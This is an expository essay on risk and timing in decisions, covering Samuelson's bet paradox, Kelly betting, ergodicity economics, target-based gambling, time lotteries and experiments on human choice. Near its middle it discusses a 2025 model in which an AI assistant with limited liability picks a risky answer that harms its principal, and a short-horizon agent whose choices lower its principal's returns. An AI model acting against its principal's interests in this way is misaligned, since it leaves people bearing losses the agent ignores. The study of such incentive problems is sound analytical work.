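In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson described offering his lunch colleagues a coin-toss bet that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One colleague refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would accept 100 such bets. Many people would choose the same way, and the odds seem to support them. A single bet loses money half the time. A hundred bets gain $5,000 on average and lose money only if the bettor wins 33 or fewer, which happens about once in 2,300 attempts.

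Samuelson proved that if the colleague would refuse a single bet at every level of wealth he could reach during the sequence, he should refuse the sequence too. He would refuse the last bet, whatever had happened before it. With two bets left, the offer then comes down to one bet now, which he also refuses. The same reasoning works back to the first bet. A contract that forces him to play all 100 makes the offer worse. The colleague looked at the probability of a loss, but a person who maximises expected utility also has to consider its size, which can reach $10,000 over 100 bets.

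Under exponential utility, an agent refuses the single bet if β is below about −0.0048 per dollar. At β = −0.01, one bet is worth −$35.54 and 100 bets are worth −$3,554, so the agent would pay more than $3,500 to avoid the 100 bets, even though together they almost always make money. Samuelson thought his colleague should have asked for 100 bets of one hundredth the size, each winning $2 or losing $1. The same agent values these smaller bets at $48.87 in total, close to their mean of $50, because they split the risk of one bet into small independent parts instead of adding 99 more full-size bets.

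The theorem assumes that the colleague would refuse the bet at every wealth from $10,000 below his present level to $20,000 above it, but he said only that he refused it at his present level. Samuelson concedes in his last footnote that a long sequence can be worth accepting if single bets become acceptable at higher wealth and losses at lower wealth are not infinitely bad.

An agent may accept a bet it would otherwise refuse if it can decide afterwards whether to bet again. Suppose an agent with logarithmic utility is offered an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. It refuses a single bet if it has less than $200. With $195, for example, the bet has a certainty equivalent of $193.71, so the agent declines. If it can choose whether to take a second bet after seeing the first result, it bets again after a win, when it has $395, and stops after a loss, when it has $95. This plan has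 a certainty equivalent of $199.50, so the agent takes the first bet. It would refuse if it had to commit to both bets in advance, because two losses would leave it $5 in debt and logarithmic utility falls to minus infinity as wealth approaches zero.

Economists disagree about packages of bets that an agent cannot leave early. *Adding Risks* (Ross, 1999) found that an agent maximising expected utility can accept a long series of good bets while refusing each one alone, and that this is "quite usual". *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion* (Whelan, 2024) reached the opposite conclusion for agents whose Arrow–Pratt coefficient falls with wealth. With utility −1/W, where W is wealth, an agent accepts one of Samuelson's bets if it has more than $400 but needs about $435 to accept a package of two, so an agent with $420 takes the single bet and refuses the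 package. Whelan calculates that an agent needs $1,103 to accept a package of 11.

These results rest on different utility functions. Ross's conditions, as Whelan describes them, limit how bad losses can be and let the utility of gains grow without limit. Under −1/W, losing everything is infinitely bad and gains have a ceiling. Much of the increase to $1,103 comes from the need to avoid losing everything, since 11 losses cost $1,100. Whelan's general proof for small bets is less convincing than the numerical results, because its approximation makes longer packages look worse even under exponential utility, where length makes no difference in the exact calculation.

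### Staking a share of wealth

An investor usually chooses what fraction of current wealth to put at risk, so gains and losses compound. According to The Economist's *Robert Merton and the effect of time on portfolio choice* (2019), the folk wisdom of the 1960s was that young people should hold riskier portfolios because time makes shares less risky. In 1969 Samuelson and Robert Merton published companion papers showing that, under certain assumptions, the horizon makes no difference to how much risk an investor should take.

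Their result assumes constant relative risk aversion. The utility of wealth x is x^(1−R)/(1−R), where R measures risk aversion, or log x if R = 1. The square root corresponds to R = ½ and −1/x to R = 2. Suppose the agent has wealth W and the remaining rounds multiply it by a random factor X. For R other than 1,

f(W · X) = W^(1−R) · f(X)

Present wealth W multiplies the utility of every option by the same positive number, so it cannot change their order. With logarithmic utility, it adds log W to every option instead, which also leaves the order unchanged. If returns are also independent across rounds, future rounds contribute the same factor or term to every option. The agent then faces the same problem in every round and stakes the same share of its wealth each time.

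Merton (1969), in *Lifetime Portfolio Selection under Uncertainty*, studied an investor who trades continuously and also chooses how much to consume. The best share in the risky asset is

(μ − r) / (Rσ²)

where μ is the asset's expected return, r is the safe return and σ² is the variance of the risky return per year. With an expected return of 7%, a safe return of 2%, a standard deviation of 20% and R = 2.5, the investor keeps half of their wealth in the risky asset, whether they have 40 years left or one. The share does not depend on how strongly they discount future consumption either, although the amount they consume does.

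An investor may change the share of wealth held in risky assets as the horizon shrinks if their risk aversion changes with wealth or if they can predict returns. Merton notes that age would also have systematic effects if the investor valued the wealth left at the end by a different kind of utility function.

Future income also affects how much to stake. An investor with 100 in hand and a certain 50 still to come has a total wealth of 150, if they can borrow against the 50. If they would stake half of their total wealth, they should stake 75 now, which is three quarters of the money in hand. As the income arrives, that fraction falls towards half, even though R has not changed. The advice to take less risk with age can therefore be right for someone with a salary, even if shares do not become safer over time.

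### The growth rate

Wheeler's *Function-Coherent Gambles* discusses a bet that increases the stake by 50% on heads and reduces it by 40% on tails. If a player stakes everything each time, average wealth grows by a factor of ½ · 1.5 + ½ · 0.6 = 1.05 per toss. But one head and one tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so the typical factor per toss is √0.9 ≈ 0.95. After 30 tosses, mean wealth is 4.32 times the starting amount, while median wealth is 0.21 times the starting amount. Only 29% of players are ahead, and a few very lucky ones account for the high mean.

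The table shows the share that different agents stake in every round, along with their wealth after 30 rounds if they start with 1.

| Utility of final wealth | Share staked | Mean wealth | Median wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100% | 4.32 | 0.21 |
| Square root | 50% | 2.10 | 1.00 |
| Logarithm | 25% | 1.45 | 1.20 |
| −1/x | 12.46% | 1.20 | 1.15 |

The logarithmic agent follows the Kelly criterion, which John Kelly published in 1956. The criterion chooses the stake that gives the fastest long-run growth. If a player stakes a share s and H of the first T tosses are heads, wealth becomes (1 + 0.5s)^H · (1 − 0.4s)^(T−H). Taking the logarithm and dividing by T gives the growth rate per toss. As T increases, the proportion of heads approaches one half, so the growth rate approaches

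½ · log(1 + 0.5s) + ½ · log(1 − 0.4s)

This is also the expected logarithm of the wealth factor in a single round, and it is highest at s = 25%. For an even-money bet that wins with probability p above one half, the Kelly stake is a fraction 2p − 1 of current wealth, as *A Quantum Double-or-Nothing Game* explains, so a player with a 60% chance of winning stakes 20%.

Kelly betting can involve large swings in wealth. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* penalises these swings by dividing the mean of the log factor by its standard deviation, which makes the best stake for the same 60% bet zero.

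Ergodicity economics treats growth over time as the basic objective. A process is ergodic if its average over one long run equals its average over many parallel runs. Wealth in the coin game is not ergodic, because the average across players rises while almost any one player's wealth eventually falls towards zero. Advocates argue that a person lives through one sequence of events, so the average across parallel players is the wrong thing to maximise. Maximising the growth rate over time instead amounts to logarithmic utility if gains multiply and linear utility if they add. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* reports an experiment in which people's choices shifted in the direction this predicts.

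*The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* argues that when Daniel Bernoulli proposed logarithmic utility in 1738, he inadvertently calculated this growth rate. It objects that other utility functions are arbitrary and could be misused to justify reckless behaviour.

Expected-utility theorists accept that, over a long enough sequence of bets, the Kelly player almost certainly ends up richer than a player with a different strategy, but they deny that the other player should therefore switch. Samuelson (1971) makes this argument in *The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing*. *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big* (2011), a reprint of a 1979 paper, repeats the argument, noting that the other player may still prefer their own strategy because of their tastes for risk.

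The square-root agent in the table shows how both claims can hold. After 1,000 rounds, a Kelly player has about a 96% chance of being ahead of it. Yet under the agent's utility, its strategy has a certainty equivalent 22 times that of the Kelly strategy. In the remaining 4% of cases, its gains are large enough to outweigh the rest under that utility. These gains matter more as the number of rounds grows, so playing longer does not bring the two strategies closer in value.

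The dispute is therefore about whose preferences count. Ross observes that claiming everyone should maximise growth implies that every other utility function is irrational. He adds that over very long horizons, the best policies for other utility functions approach those for utilities with constant relative risk aversion, and the logarithm is only one of these. Maximising growth suits someone who wants a good typical outcome over many rounds, but with one round left, a law about long sequences gives no reason to choose the Kelly stake.

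Dominik Baumann and colleagues brought this idea to reinforcement learning in 2023. Their agents learn from data how to transform the accumulated return so that its average change over one long run matches its expected change. The agents then maximise the expected sum of these changes. In the coin game, the transformation is the logarithm, and the reward for a step is log(new wealth / old wealth). These rewards add up to the logarithm of total growth, so an ordinary learning algorithm can maximise them.

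This saves the designer from choosing a utility function, but the environment then determines the agent's attitude to risk. If gains add instead of multiplying, the agent becomes risk-neutral, even if its user is not. If only a few rounds remain, the agent still acts as if many remained.

### A target and a deadline

The argument for Kelly betting relies on the chance of ending up richer than someone else. Samuelson considered a similar rule in his 1963 paper, which was to choose whichever of two options is more likely to leave you better off. Under this rule, his colleague was right to accept 100 bets, but he should also have accepted a package of two, which he refused even though it comes out ahead three quarters of the time. He should also accept a bet that wins a million dollars with probability 51% and loses a million otherwise.

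The rule can also lead to circular preferences. Suppose X has slightly more than an even chance of a small gain and otherwise brings a large loss, Y changes nothing, and Z has slightly more than an even chance of a small loss and otherwise brings a large gain. The rule ranks X above Y and Y above Z, but it also ranks Z above X. This is because X does better than Z only when X brings the small gain and Z the small loss, which happens in about a quarter of cases if the two are independent.

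A threshold objective avoids these cycles because it compares every option with the same fixed target. With this objective, the best choice also depends on how many rounds are left. Suppose an agent chooses in each round between a sure 1 point and an even chance of 0 or 2, so both options average 1 point. The table gives the highest possible probability of reaching the target, with the best first choice in brackets.

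| Rounds left | 2 points needed | 3 points needed | 4 points needed | 5 points needed | 6 points needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 (gamble) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 (safe) | 0.5 (either) | 0.25 (gamble) | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 (either) | 1 (safe) | 0.625 (gamble) | 0.25 (either) | 0.125 (gamble) |
| 4 | 1 (either) | 1 (either) | 1 (safe) | 0.625 (either) | 0.375 (gamble) |
| 5 | 1 (either) | 1 (either) | 1 (either) | 1 (safe) | 0.688 (gamble) |

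If the agent gambles with 3 rounds left and 4 points needed, a win leaves 2 points to collect in 2 rounds, which it can do with certainty. A loss leaves 4 points to collect in 2 rounds, which requires two wins and has probability 0.25. Gambling first therefore gives the agent a ½ · 1 + ½ · 0.25 = 0.625 chance of reaching 4 points. Taking the sure point first leaves 3 points to collect in 2 rounds, which has probability 0.5.

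The agent should play safe if the points it needs do not exceed the rounds left, and gamble if they do. This rule follows from how each choice changes the shortfall, which is the points needed minus the rounds left. A sure point leaves the shortfall unchanged because both numbers fall by 1, while a gamble raises or lowers it by 1 with equal probability. An agent with a positive shortfall must bring it to zero before the rounds run out, so a safe choice never helps and often wastes a round. Once the shortfall reaches zero, the agent can guarantee success by taking a sure point every round.

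The same agent can therefore look risk-seeking in one round and risk-averse in the next. If it needs 4 points, it plays safe with 4 rounds left but gambles with 3. It may even take a gamble that is worth less on average than the safe option. With one round left and 2 points needed, it prefers a 10% chance of 2 points to a sure 1, because 1 point would not reach the target.

Foraging theory has a similar rule for animals, called the energy-budget rule. In 1981 David Stephens considered an animal that must collect enough energy by dusk to survive the night. It should choose the less variable food source if its expected intake covers its needs, and the more variable one if not. Suppose intake is roughly normally distributed and the animal needs 100 units. With a mean of 110, its risk of starving is 2% if the standard deviation is 5 and 31% if it is 20. With a mean of 90, the risks are 98% and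 69%. As dusk approaches, an animal that has found little food should switch to the more variable source.

If the agent can also choose the size of its bets, the best plan depends on whether the odds are in its favour. In 1965 Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved that, for even-money bets with unfavourable odds and no deadline, bold play maximises the chance of reaching a target. In bold play, the gambler stakes everything at every step, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. Suppose someone has $25, needs $100 and can bet on red at an American roulette wheel, where red wins 18 times in 38. Bold play succeeds 22.4% of the time. Betting one dollar at a time succeeds about once in 2,900 attempts, because the gambler has to make many more bets at unfavourable odds.

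Favourable odds reverse this advice if there is no deadline. With a 60% chance of winning each bet, a gambler who has half the target and stakes 1% of the target each time is almost certain to reach it. In 1993, Martin Kulldorff studied favourable games with a deadline, which forces larger bets. With one bet left, the same gambler must stake everything and succeeds with probability 60%. With three left, the best plan starts by staking half of the money and succeeds with probability 64.8%. The first bet can be smaller because the extra rounds give the gambler a chance to recover from an early loss.

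### Running out of money

An agent can also become sensitive to risk while maximising the expected sum of its rewards. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent with a budget that rises and falls with its rewards. The episode ends if the budget reaches zero. The agent cannot lose more than it has, so with a budget of b, a reward of R counts as max(−b, R).

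This rule has two effects that pull in opposite directions. Limited liability makes gambles more attractive when the budget is small, because the agent never pays the part of a loss that exceeds its budget. The threat of ruin makes them less attractive when many rounds remain, because an agent that goes broke loses all its future rewards. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove conditions under which each effect dominates:

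- with a large enough budget, the agent chooses the action with the highest expected reward, and the budget it needs for this falls as the end approaches;
- with a small budget and a long horizon, it tends to choose the action that is most likely to keep it going;
- with a small budget and little time left, it tends to choose the action with the best upside and disregard the size of the possible losses.

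They call the last pattern risk-seeking but note that their definition differs from the usual one, which is based on the curvature of a utility function.

One example is a game with two coins. The silver coin always pays $1, and the gold coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability. An agent with $1 that maximises its expected final budget should choose gold first if there are 3 rounds and silver first if there are 10.

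| Rounds left | Gold first | Silver first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.50 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 6.875 | 6.50 |
| 5 | 7.72 | 7.63 |
| 8 | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| 9 | 9.50 | 10.00 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 11.00 |

With one round left, gold gives an even chance of $11 or nothing, although its average payoff would be zero without limited liability. With ten rounds left, the first dollar keeps the agent in a game worth $11, so risking it is a mistake. The choice also depends on the budget. In the last round, an agent with more than $8 prefers silver because it now has enough money to lose.

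A second example is an AI assistant whose user leaves once their accumulated satisfaction falls to zero. Asking the user for more detail always adds 1. A moderate answer adds 10 with probability 90% and subtracts 20 otherwise, for a mean of 7. A highly detailed answer adds 10 with probability 95% and subtracts 100 otherwise, for a mean of 4.5. If satisfaction is 10 and one round is left, the assistant can lose at most 10. The mean changes for the three options are then 1, 8 and 9, in that order, so it chooses the highly detailed answer. If satisfaction is low and many rounds are left, it asks for more detail until satisfaction is high enough that the user would stay after a mistake.

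Jarne Ornia and colleagues also gave the coin game to five language models. When told to compute for as long as they needed, all three reasoning models (OpenAI o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose gold with 3 rounds and silver with 10. When told to answer quickly, they chose silver with 3 rounds too. The two models without extended reasoning chose silver in both games. The researchers present this as a qualitative illustration, and it is weak evidence about the models' attitudes to risk. The models were asked to maximise expected return and told that play would stop if the money ran out, but not whether a player who lost $10 with only $1 in hand would owe the other $9. Silver is the right choice if the debt remains. Gemini counted the full $10 loss in the last round of its 10-round calculation, but not in its 3-round calculation.

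In the model, liability is also one reason an agent can act against the interests of its principal, the person it works for. If the principal has to bear the full loss of 100 from a bad answer, the moderate answer is better for the principal in the last round, but the assistant still chooses the detailed one. A larger penalty would not change its choice, because it already ignores any loss beyond its remaining 10. Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that the principal must instead raise the reward for outcomes that only safer actions can produce, though such outcomes do not always exist.

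The other source is the horizon. An agent may plan only a few rounds ahead because its designer chose a short horizon or because longer planning takes too much computation. In the coin game, an agent that plans for 3 rounds chooses gold first, which ends the game at once half the time. If its principal cares about 10 rounds, that choice lowers the expected final budget from $11 to $10, even if the agent plays perfectly afterwards. A longer planning horizon corrects this. In Jarne Ornia and colleagues' approximation, the number of extra rounds needed grows with the value of the risky plan and shrinks as the safer action's survival advantage increases. In their calculations, an agent kept choosing a risky action until its horizon reached between 100 and 200 rounds.

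## How is a prize valued when its date of arrival is uncertain?

A time lottery is a gamble in which the prize is fixed and its date of arrival is random. For example, someone who invests in a research venture may know roughly what the product will earn but not when it will be ready. An agent is risk-averse over dates if it would rather receive the prize for certain on the average date than take the lottery, and risk-seeking over dates if it prefers the lottery.

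An agent that maximises its expected discounted return is risk-seeking about when a prize arrives. With γ = 0.5, a prize of 1 that is certain to arrive at step 2 is worth γ² = 0.25. If the prize is equally likely to arrive at step 1 or step 3, the average date is the same, but the prize is worth ½ · 0.5 + ½ · 0.125 = 0.3125, as much as if it were certain to arrive at about step 1.68. The value is higher because arriving a step early adds 0.25, while arriving a step late removes only 0.125. The agent prefers the uncertain date for every γ between 0 and 1, because γᵗ is convex in t.

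Changing the discount function cannot make an agent risk-averse over all dates. The supplement to *Time lotteries and stochastic impatience* (DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2020) proves that an agent that multiplies a prize's value by a date-dependent weight is risk-seeking over dates exactly when the weights are convex. Exponential and hyperbolic weights are both convex. Risk aversion would require concave weights, which fall at least as fast at every later step as at the first and so eventually turn negative.

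The supplement also states that an agent can be averse to an even chance of the prize arriving one step earlier or later at only finitely many dates. Its proof shows only that any such aversion must fade towards zero. If the weights are 1, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4, 0.25, 0.2 and so on, halving every two steps, the agent is averse at every odd date. At step 1, the sure date is worth 0.8, while an even chance of step 0 or step 2 is worth 0.75.

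### One curve for amounts and dates

Applying a utility function f to the discounted return can remove the preference for random dates. The table compares the sure date with the lottery for several choices of f, again with γ = 0.5. The last column gives the sure date that the agent values as much as the lottery.

| f(x) | Attitude to amounts | Step 2 for certain | Step 1 or step 3 | Equivalent sure date |
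|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | Risk-seeking | 0.0625 | 0.133 | 1.46 |
| x | Risk-neutral | 0.25 | 0.3125 | 1.68 |
| √x | Risk-averse | 0.5 | 0.530 | 1.83 |
| log x | Risk-averse | −1.386 | −1.386 | 2 |
| −1/x | Risk-averse | −4 | −5 | 2.32 |

Logarithmic utility turns the discount factor γᵗ into t · log γ, which is linear in t, so the agent cares only about the average date. A utility more concave than the logarithm makes the agent averse to random dates. Among utilities with constant relative risk aversion R, the agent seeks risk over dates if R is below 1 and avoids it if R is above 1.

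The function f therefore determines the agent's attitude to risk in both amounts and dates. No f describes someone who is neutral about risk in amounts but wants a reliable delivery date, or someone who strongly dislikes risk in amounts but enjoys an uncertain date. When there is no risk, the choice of f does not affect how long the agent will wait for a larger sum, because every increasing f ranks dated payments by γᵗ times the amount.

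The agent's attitude to uncertain dates also depends on what else it has. Suppose the agent with f(x) = −1/x has already collected 1. The sure date gives −1/1.25 = −0.8, while the lottery gives the average of −1/1.5 and −1/1.125, which is −0.778, so the agent now prefers the lottery. In general, an agent with other wealth w avoids small risks in the date of a prize with discounted value y only if R is above 1 + w/y. For a $20 prize and other wealth of $10,000, R would have to exceed 501. If people avoid date risk in small prizes, they are probably not applying one f to everything they own.

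Under exponential utility, the agent's other wealth doesn't affect its choice, but the size of the prize does. With β = −0.1, the agent seeks risk over dates when the prize's discounted value is below 10 and avoids it when the value is above 10. For a prize of 8, it prefers the lottery between steps 1 and 3 to the sure date, and for a prize of 100 it prefers the sure date. If both options are moved far enough into the future, it chooses the lottery for the prize of 100 as well, because discounting weakens its risk aversion.

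### Stochastic impatience

An agent with R above 1 avoids random dates, but it also makes another choice that many people would find odd. Suppose a coin toss decides between two dated prizes, and the agent can choose how to pair the prizes with the dates:

- Option A pays 2 at step 2 on heads and 1 at step 3 on tails.
- Option B pays 1 at step 2 on heads and 2 at step 3 on tails.

DeJarnette and colleagues call a preference for A over B "stochastic impatience". The agent prefers to receive the larger prize on the earlier date, much as an impatient agent facing no risk prefers to receive any prize sooner. An agent that maximises expected discounted return always has this preference. At γ = 0.5, for example, A is worth 0.3125 and B is worth 0.25.

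These values equal those of the earlier time lottery and sure date, which explains why stochastic impatience conflicts with aversion to random dates. To an agent with γ = 0.5, receiving 2 at step 2 is as good as receiving 1 at step 1, and 2 at step 3 is as good as 1 at step 2. If the agent can swap equally good payments inside a coin toss, A becomes an even chance of receiving 1 at step 1 or step 3, and B becomes 1 at step 2 for certain. An agent that refuses the time lottery must therefore choose B. The agent with f(x) = −1/x does so, since it values A at −5 and B at −4.

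DeJarnette and colleagues prove a much broader version of this result, which covers many kinds of discounting and many models that do not maximise expected utility. If any of these models allows someone, even once, to prefer receiving the prize on a time lottery's average date to the lottery itself, it must also allow a violation of stochastic impatience.

Option A has the higher expected discounted value, but one of its outcomes is a small prize that also comes late. Option B pairs the later date with the larger prize. Choosing B violates stochastic impatience, but it is consistent and can be a sensible way to avoid risk, so the theorem does not show that aversion to random dates is irrational.

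DeJarnette and colleagues offer one model for each answer. To keep stochastic impatience, they relax independence, the rule that allows the swaps inside the coin toss. Independence still holds for gambles that pay on the same date, but the agent may no longer exchange a payment at one date for an equally good payment at another. To give up stochastic impatience instead, they keep expected utility and add a second curve:

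E φ( D(t) · u(x) )

Here D(t) is the discount weight, u(x) is the utility of the amount x, and φ is a further utility function applied to the product D(t)u(x). For a single prize, the objective E f(G) is the special case in which u(x) = x. With a separate u, the designer can change the agent's attitude to amounts without changing its attitude to dates, though φ still affects both.

The supplement shows that Epstein–Zin preferences, which separate risk aversion from the willingness to shift consumption over time, can produce aversion to random dates, but only if risk aversion, R, is above both 1 and the agent's dislike of uneven consumption. The required R grows without limit as the prize shrinks. For example, suppose γ = 0.95, the agent does not mind uneven consumption, and the prize raises one period's consumption by 10%. By the supplement's formula, R must be above about 210 before the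 agent prefers a sure date to an even chance of receiving the prize one step earlier or later.

### What people choose

DeJarnette and colleagues tested the discounting prediction on 196 students. Each student made five choices between options with the same prize and the same average date, and was paid for one choice picked at random. In the first three questions, the safer option had a certain date. In the other two, both options had random dates, but the safer option's date varied less. The experiment had two versions with different amounts, dates and probabilities. The table gives the share of students who chose the safer option in each version, as reported by Berman and Kirstein (2021) in *Risk Preferences in Time Lotteries*.

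| Question | Long version | Short version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| 2 | 50.5% | 55.0% |
| 3 | 48.6% | 37.4% |
| 4 | 64.8% | 38.5% |
| 5 | 73.3% | 52.8% |

DeJarnette and colleagues emphasise that almost all of their subjects violated the prediction. According to *Monotone additive statistics* (2021), only 2.9% took the riskier date in all five questions, and 12.4% took the safer date in all five. The 2.9% is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who chose by tossing a coin would take the riskier date all five times only 3.1% of the time. The long version gives stronger evidence, because about two thirds or more chose the safer date in three questions, and indifferent people would rarely produce such large majorities. But in the short version, most people chose the riskier date in two questions.

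The prediction also specifies which option a person should choose, but the predicted preference is weak. The first question's growth rates match a choice between $20 in two weeks and a lottery that pays $20 either in one week, with a 75% chance, or in five weeks, with a 25% chance. Even a person who discounts by 2% a week would gain only about one cent by choosing the lottery, and a slight wish to know when the money will come could outweigh that gain. The experiment therefore shows that something besides discounting influences these choices, but it provides little evidence about how people discount.

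Other studies that Berman and Kirstein review also found mixed attitudes to uncertain timing. Chesson and Viscusi surveyed 373 business owners and managers in 2003 and attributed the departures from discounting to a dislike of ambiguity. Sebastian Ebert's 2018 study of 80 students found large differences between individuals. In 2007, Onay and Öncüler paid 55 economics undergraduates a flat fee to answer questions about hypothetical payments. For a gain of 160 Turkish lira, 75% preferred the sure date when the average delay was two months, 62% when it was six months and 22% when it was nine.

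Onay and Öncüler suggested that people may give distorted weights to probabilities. Someone who exaggerates a small chance of a very long wait will avoid a lottery with that chance, even if its average date is good. *What the Future Holds and When* (2019) reports that people choose differently when they learn about uncertain delays from experience instead of from a description. Its models suggest that people who sample the delays encounter the rare ones too seldom and also weight probabilities differently. DeJarnette and colleagues' subjects chose between described lotteries, so people who learn the delays by waiting may choose differently.

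### Prizes per unit of time

Berman and Kirstein propose that people maximise the growth rate of their wealth, an idea from ergodicity economics. A prize x after a delay t gives a growth rate of x/t. If the delay is random, there are two ways to average this rate, and they lead to different predictions.

Suppose a prize of 1 arrives after one or three steps with equal probability. The growth rate is the prize divided by the delay, so the lottery's average rate is ½ · 1 + ½ · ⅓ = 0.667, while a sure delay of two steps gives 0.5. Berman and Kirstein call maximising this average the ensemble approach, and an agent that follows it prefers the lottery. Their time approach uses the growth rate over many repeated rounds. Two typical rounds, one with each delay, give two prizes in four steps, a rate of 0.5, so an agent that follows this approach is indifferent between the lottery and the sure delay.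 In general, this rate is the prize divided by the average delay, so it doesn't depend on the spread of the dates.

Berman and Kirstein prefer the time approach, as ergodicity economists generally do, but concede that its long-run limit may not suit people with a short horizon. The ensemble approach is the same as expected discounted return with weights of 1/t. These weights are convex, so it makes the usual prediction of risk seeking. It also seems to describe animals better, since the studies Berman and Kirstein cite found that many species consistently prefer variable delays.

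Berman and Kirstein compared the approaches by reanalysing the paid choices from DeJarnette and colleagues and the unpaid ones from Onay and Öncüler. In both sets, the more the riskier date's ensemble growth rate exceeded its time growth rate, the more often people chose the safer date. Among DeJarnette and colleagues' questions, 73.3% chose the safer date where the gap was $7.30 a week, and 38.5% did where it was $0.80. A straight line through the ten questions accounts for 67% of the variation.

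This pattern counts against the ensemble approach, which predicts that a larger gap makes the lottery more attractive. But it does not support the time approach either, because an indifferent agent has no reason to respond to the gap. Berman and Kirstein acknowledge this but argue that people were close to neutral where the gap was small. However, in the two short-version questions, 37.4% and 38.5% chose the safer date, and splits at least that uneven would occur only about 2% and 4% of the time if people were indifferent.

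The second data set is harder to interpret because half of its questions were about losses. A discounting agent prefers a sure date for a loss, since the convexity that makes random dates attractive for gains makes them unattractive for losses. Berman and Kirstein count everyone who departed from the discounting prediction as averse to date risk. For losses, these are the people who chose the random date, so only the three questions about gains measure aversion to date risk.

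A sharper proposed test makes the sure date slightly earlier than the lottery's average date. For example, people could choose between a prize after 1.75 steps and an even chance of receiving it after one step or three. The time approach favours the sure date, and the ensemble approach favours the lottery. This would not test discounting in general, because a discounting agent's choice depends on its discount factor γ. An agent with γ = 0.5 values the lottery like a sure delay of 1.68 steps and chooses the lottery, but an agent with γ = 0.9 values it like a delay of 1.95 steps and chooses the sure date.

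### Preferences that differ between lotteries

Later theoretical work has looked for models that fit mixed choices without relying on growth rates. *Risk and Intertemporal Preferences over Time Lotteries* (Pan, 2022) shows that stochastic impatience and aversion to random dates also conflict in models that satisfy only a very weak form of independence. It then describes a class of models that satisfies both properties.

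*Monotone additive statistics* keeps a different property, stationarity, which requires that adding the same delay to every option never changes a choice. The agent replaces each random date by an equivalent sure date, and adding a delay moves that equivalent by the same amount. For ordinary discounting, the equivalent date is the entropic risk measure of the date T, with log γ as its coefficient:

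(1/log γ) · log E exp(T · log γ)

A positive coefficient gives more weight to late dates and makes the agent averse to uncertainty about the date. With coefficient log 2, a prize equally likely to arrive at step 1 or step 3 is equivalent to one certain to arrive at step 2.32, as it was for f(x) = −1/x.

An agent can also average several such equivalents, and it may then accept some time lotteries and refuse others. Suppose it takes the plain average of the equivalents with coefficients −log 2 and log 2. A 75% chance of step 1 and a 25% chance of step 5 has an average date of 2 but an equivalent of 2.32, so the agent prefers a prize that is certain to arrive at step 2. With the probabilities reversed, the average date is 4 and the equivalent is 3.68, so the agent prefers the lottery to a certain prize at step 4. It dislikes a small chance of a long wait but likes a small chance of an early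 prize. No objective of the form E f(G) combines this pattern with stationarity, because for a single prize only power functions and the logarithm are stationary, and an agent that maximises the expectation of any one of these has the same attitude to every time lottery.

The first of these lotteries has the same odds as the example that matches DeJarnette and colleagues' first question. Most people in both versions chose the sure date when asked that question, and distorted probabilities would explain their choice equally well.

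## How do people gamble when rounds or time are short?

In the time-lottery experiments, people received the same prize whenever it arrived. A deadline gives them a much stronger reason to care about how delays vary. Suppose someone has to finish five tasks and can do each one by a fixed method that takes 10 seconds or a variable method that takes 2 or 18 seconds with equal probability. If the limit is 55 seconds, using the fixed method for every task always succeeds, while using the variable method for every task succeeds half the time. If the limit is 45 seconds, using the fixed method for every task always fails. The best plan is then to use the variable method until the short tasks outnumber the long ones by one, and the fixed method after that. This plan succeeds 69% of the time.

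### Reaching a target in time

In *Human risky choice under temporal constraints*, Pietras, Locey and Hackenberg (2003) gave four adults choices between fixed and variable delays. Participants kept the points from a block of five trials only if they finished all five within a time limit. The energy-budget rule for foraging animals predicts that people will choose fixed delays when the limit is generous and variable delays when it is tight. The participants showed strong preferences in line with both predictions. Their choices within a block also often matched the best plan given the time already used and the trials left. In an earlier experiment, *Risk-sensitive choice in humans as a function of an earnings budget*, Pietras and Hackenberg (2001) gave three adults a target number of points instead of a time limit. Samples this small can show that people are able to switch their preference,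 but not how commonly they do so.

In *Prospect Theory and Optimal Risky Choices with Goals*, Jarecki and Rieskamp tested 59 people online. In each block, players chose five times between the same two gambles, one safer than the other, and had to reach a points goal by the end. Everyone played 63 blocks, and five blocks picked at random paid money if the player had reached the goal. Players chose the riskier gamble 29% of the time when the goal was 20 points, 17% when it was 24 and 75% when it was 40. Excluding choices where both gambles were equally good, 75% of choices matched the plan most likely to reach the goal, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random.

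Players followed the best plan more reliably when the better gamble had a larger advantage. But their choices did not become noticeably more consistent in the fifth round, when they no longer had to think about later choices. This suggests that the difficulty of planning ahead was not the only source of error.

The gambles in that experiment differed between blocks, so the options themselves may explain some of the differences in people's choices between goals. In *Multiple Neural Mechanisms of Decision Making and Their Competition*, Kolling, Wittmann and Rushworth (2014) avoided this problem by using the same eight pairs of options in every block, in random order. Eighteen adults played 24 blocks in a brain scanner and earned a bonus of £15 to £30. They lost all the points from a block if they missed its target. The safer option had the higher expected value in six of the eight pairs, so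 a player who ignored the target would usually choose it.

Kolling and colleagues measured the need to gamble by "risk pressure", the number of points still needed divided by the number of choices left. A player who has 80 points and needs 200 with four choices left must average 30 points per choice. Players took the riskier option more often as risk pressure rose, even after the researchers controlled for the options' values. They still leaned towards safety, matching the choice of the researchers' near-optimal model more often when that choice was the safer option than when it was the riskier one, although they matched it more than half the time in both cases.

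### Simpler rules that people may use

To find the best plan, a player must consider every possible sequence of later outcomes, which is difficult when there are more than a few rounds. Jarecki and Rieskamp propose that people instead compare each outcome with the number of points they need per remaining choice. This number is the same as risk pressure, but Jarecki and Rieskamp use it as the reference point in prospect theory. In that theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, weigh losses more heavily than gains, and usually avoid risk among gains and seek it among losses.

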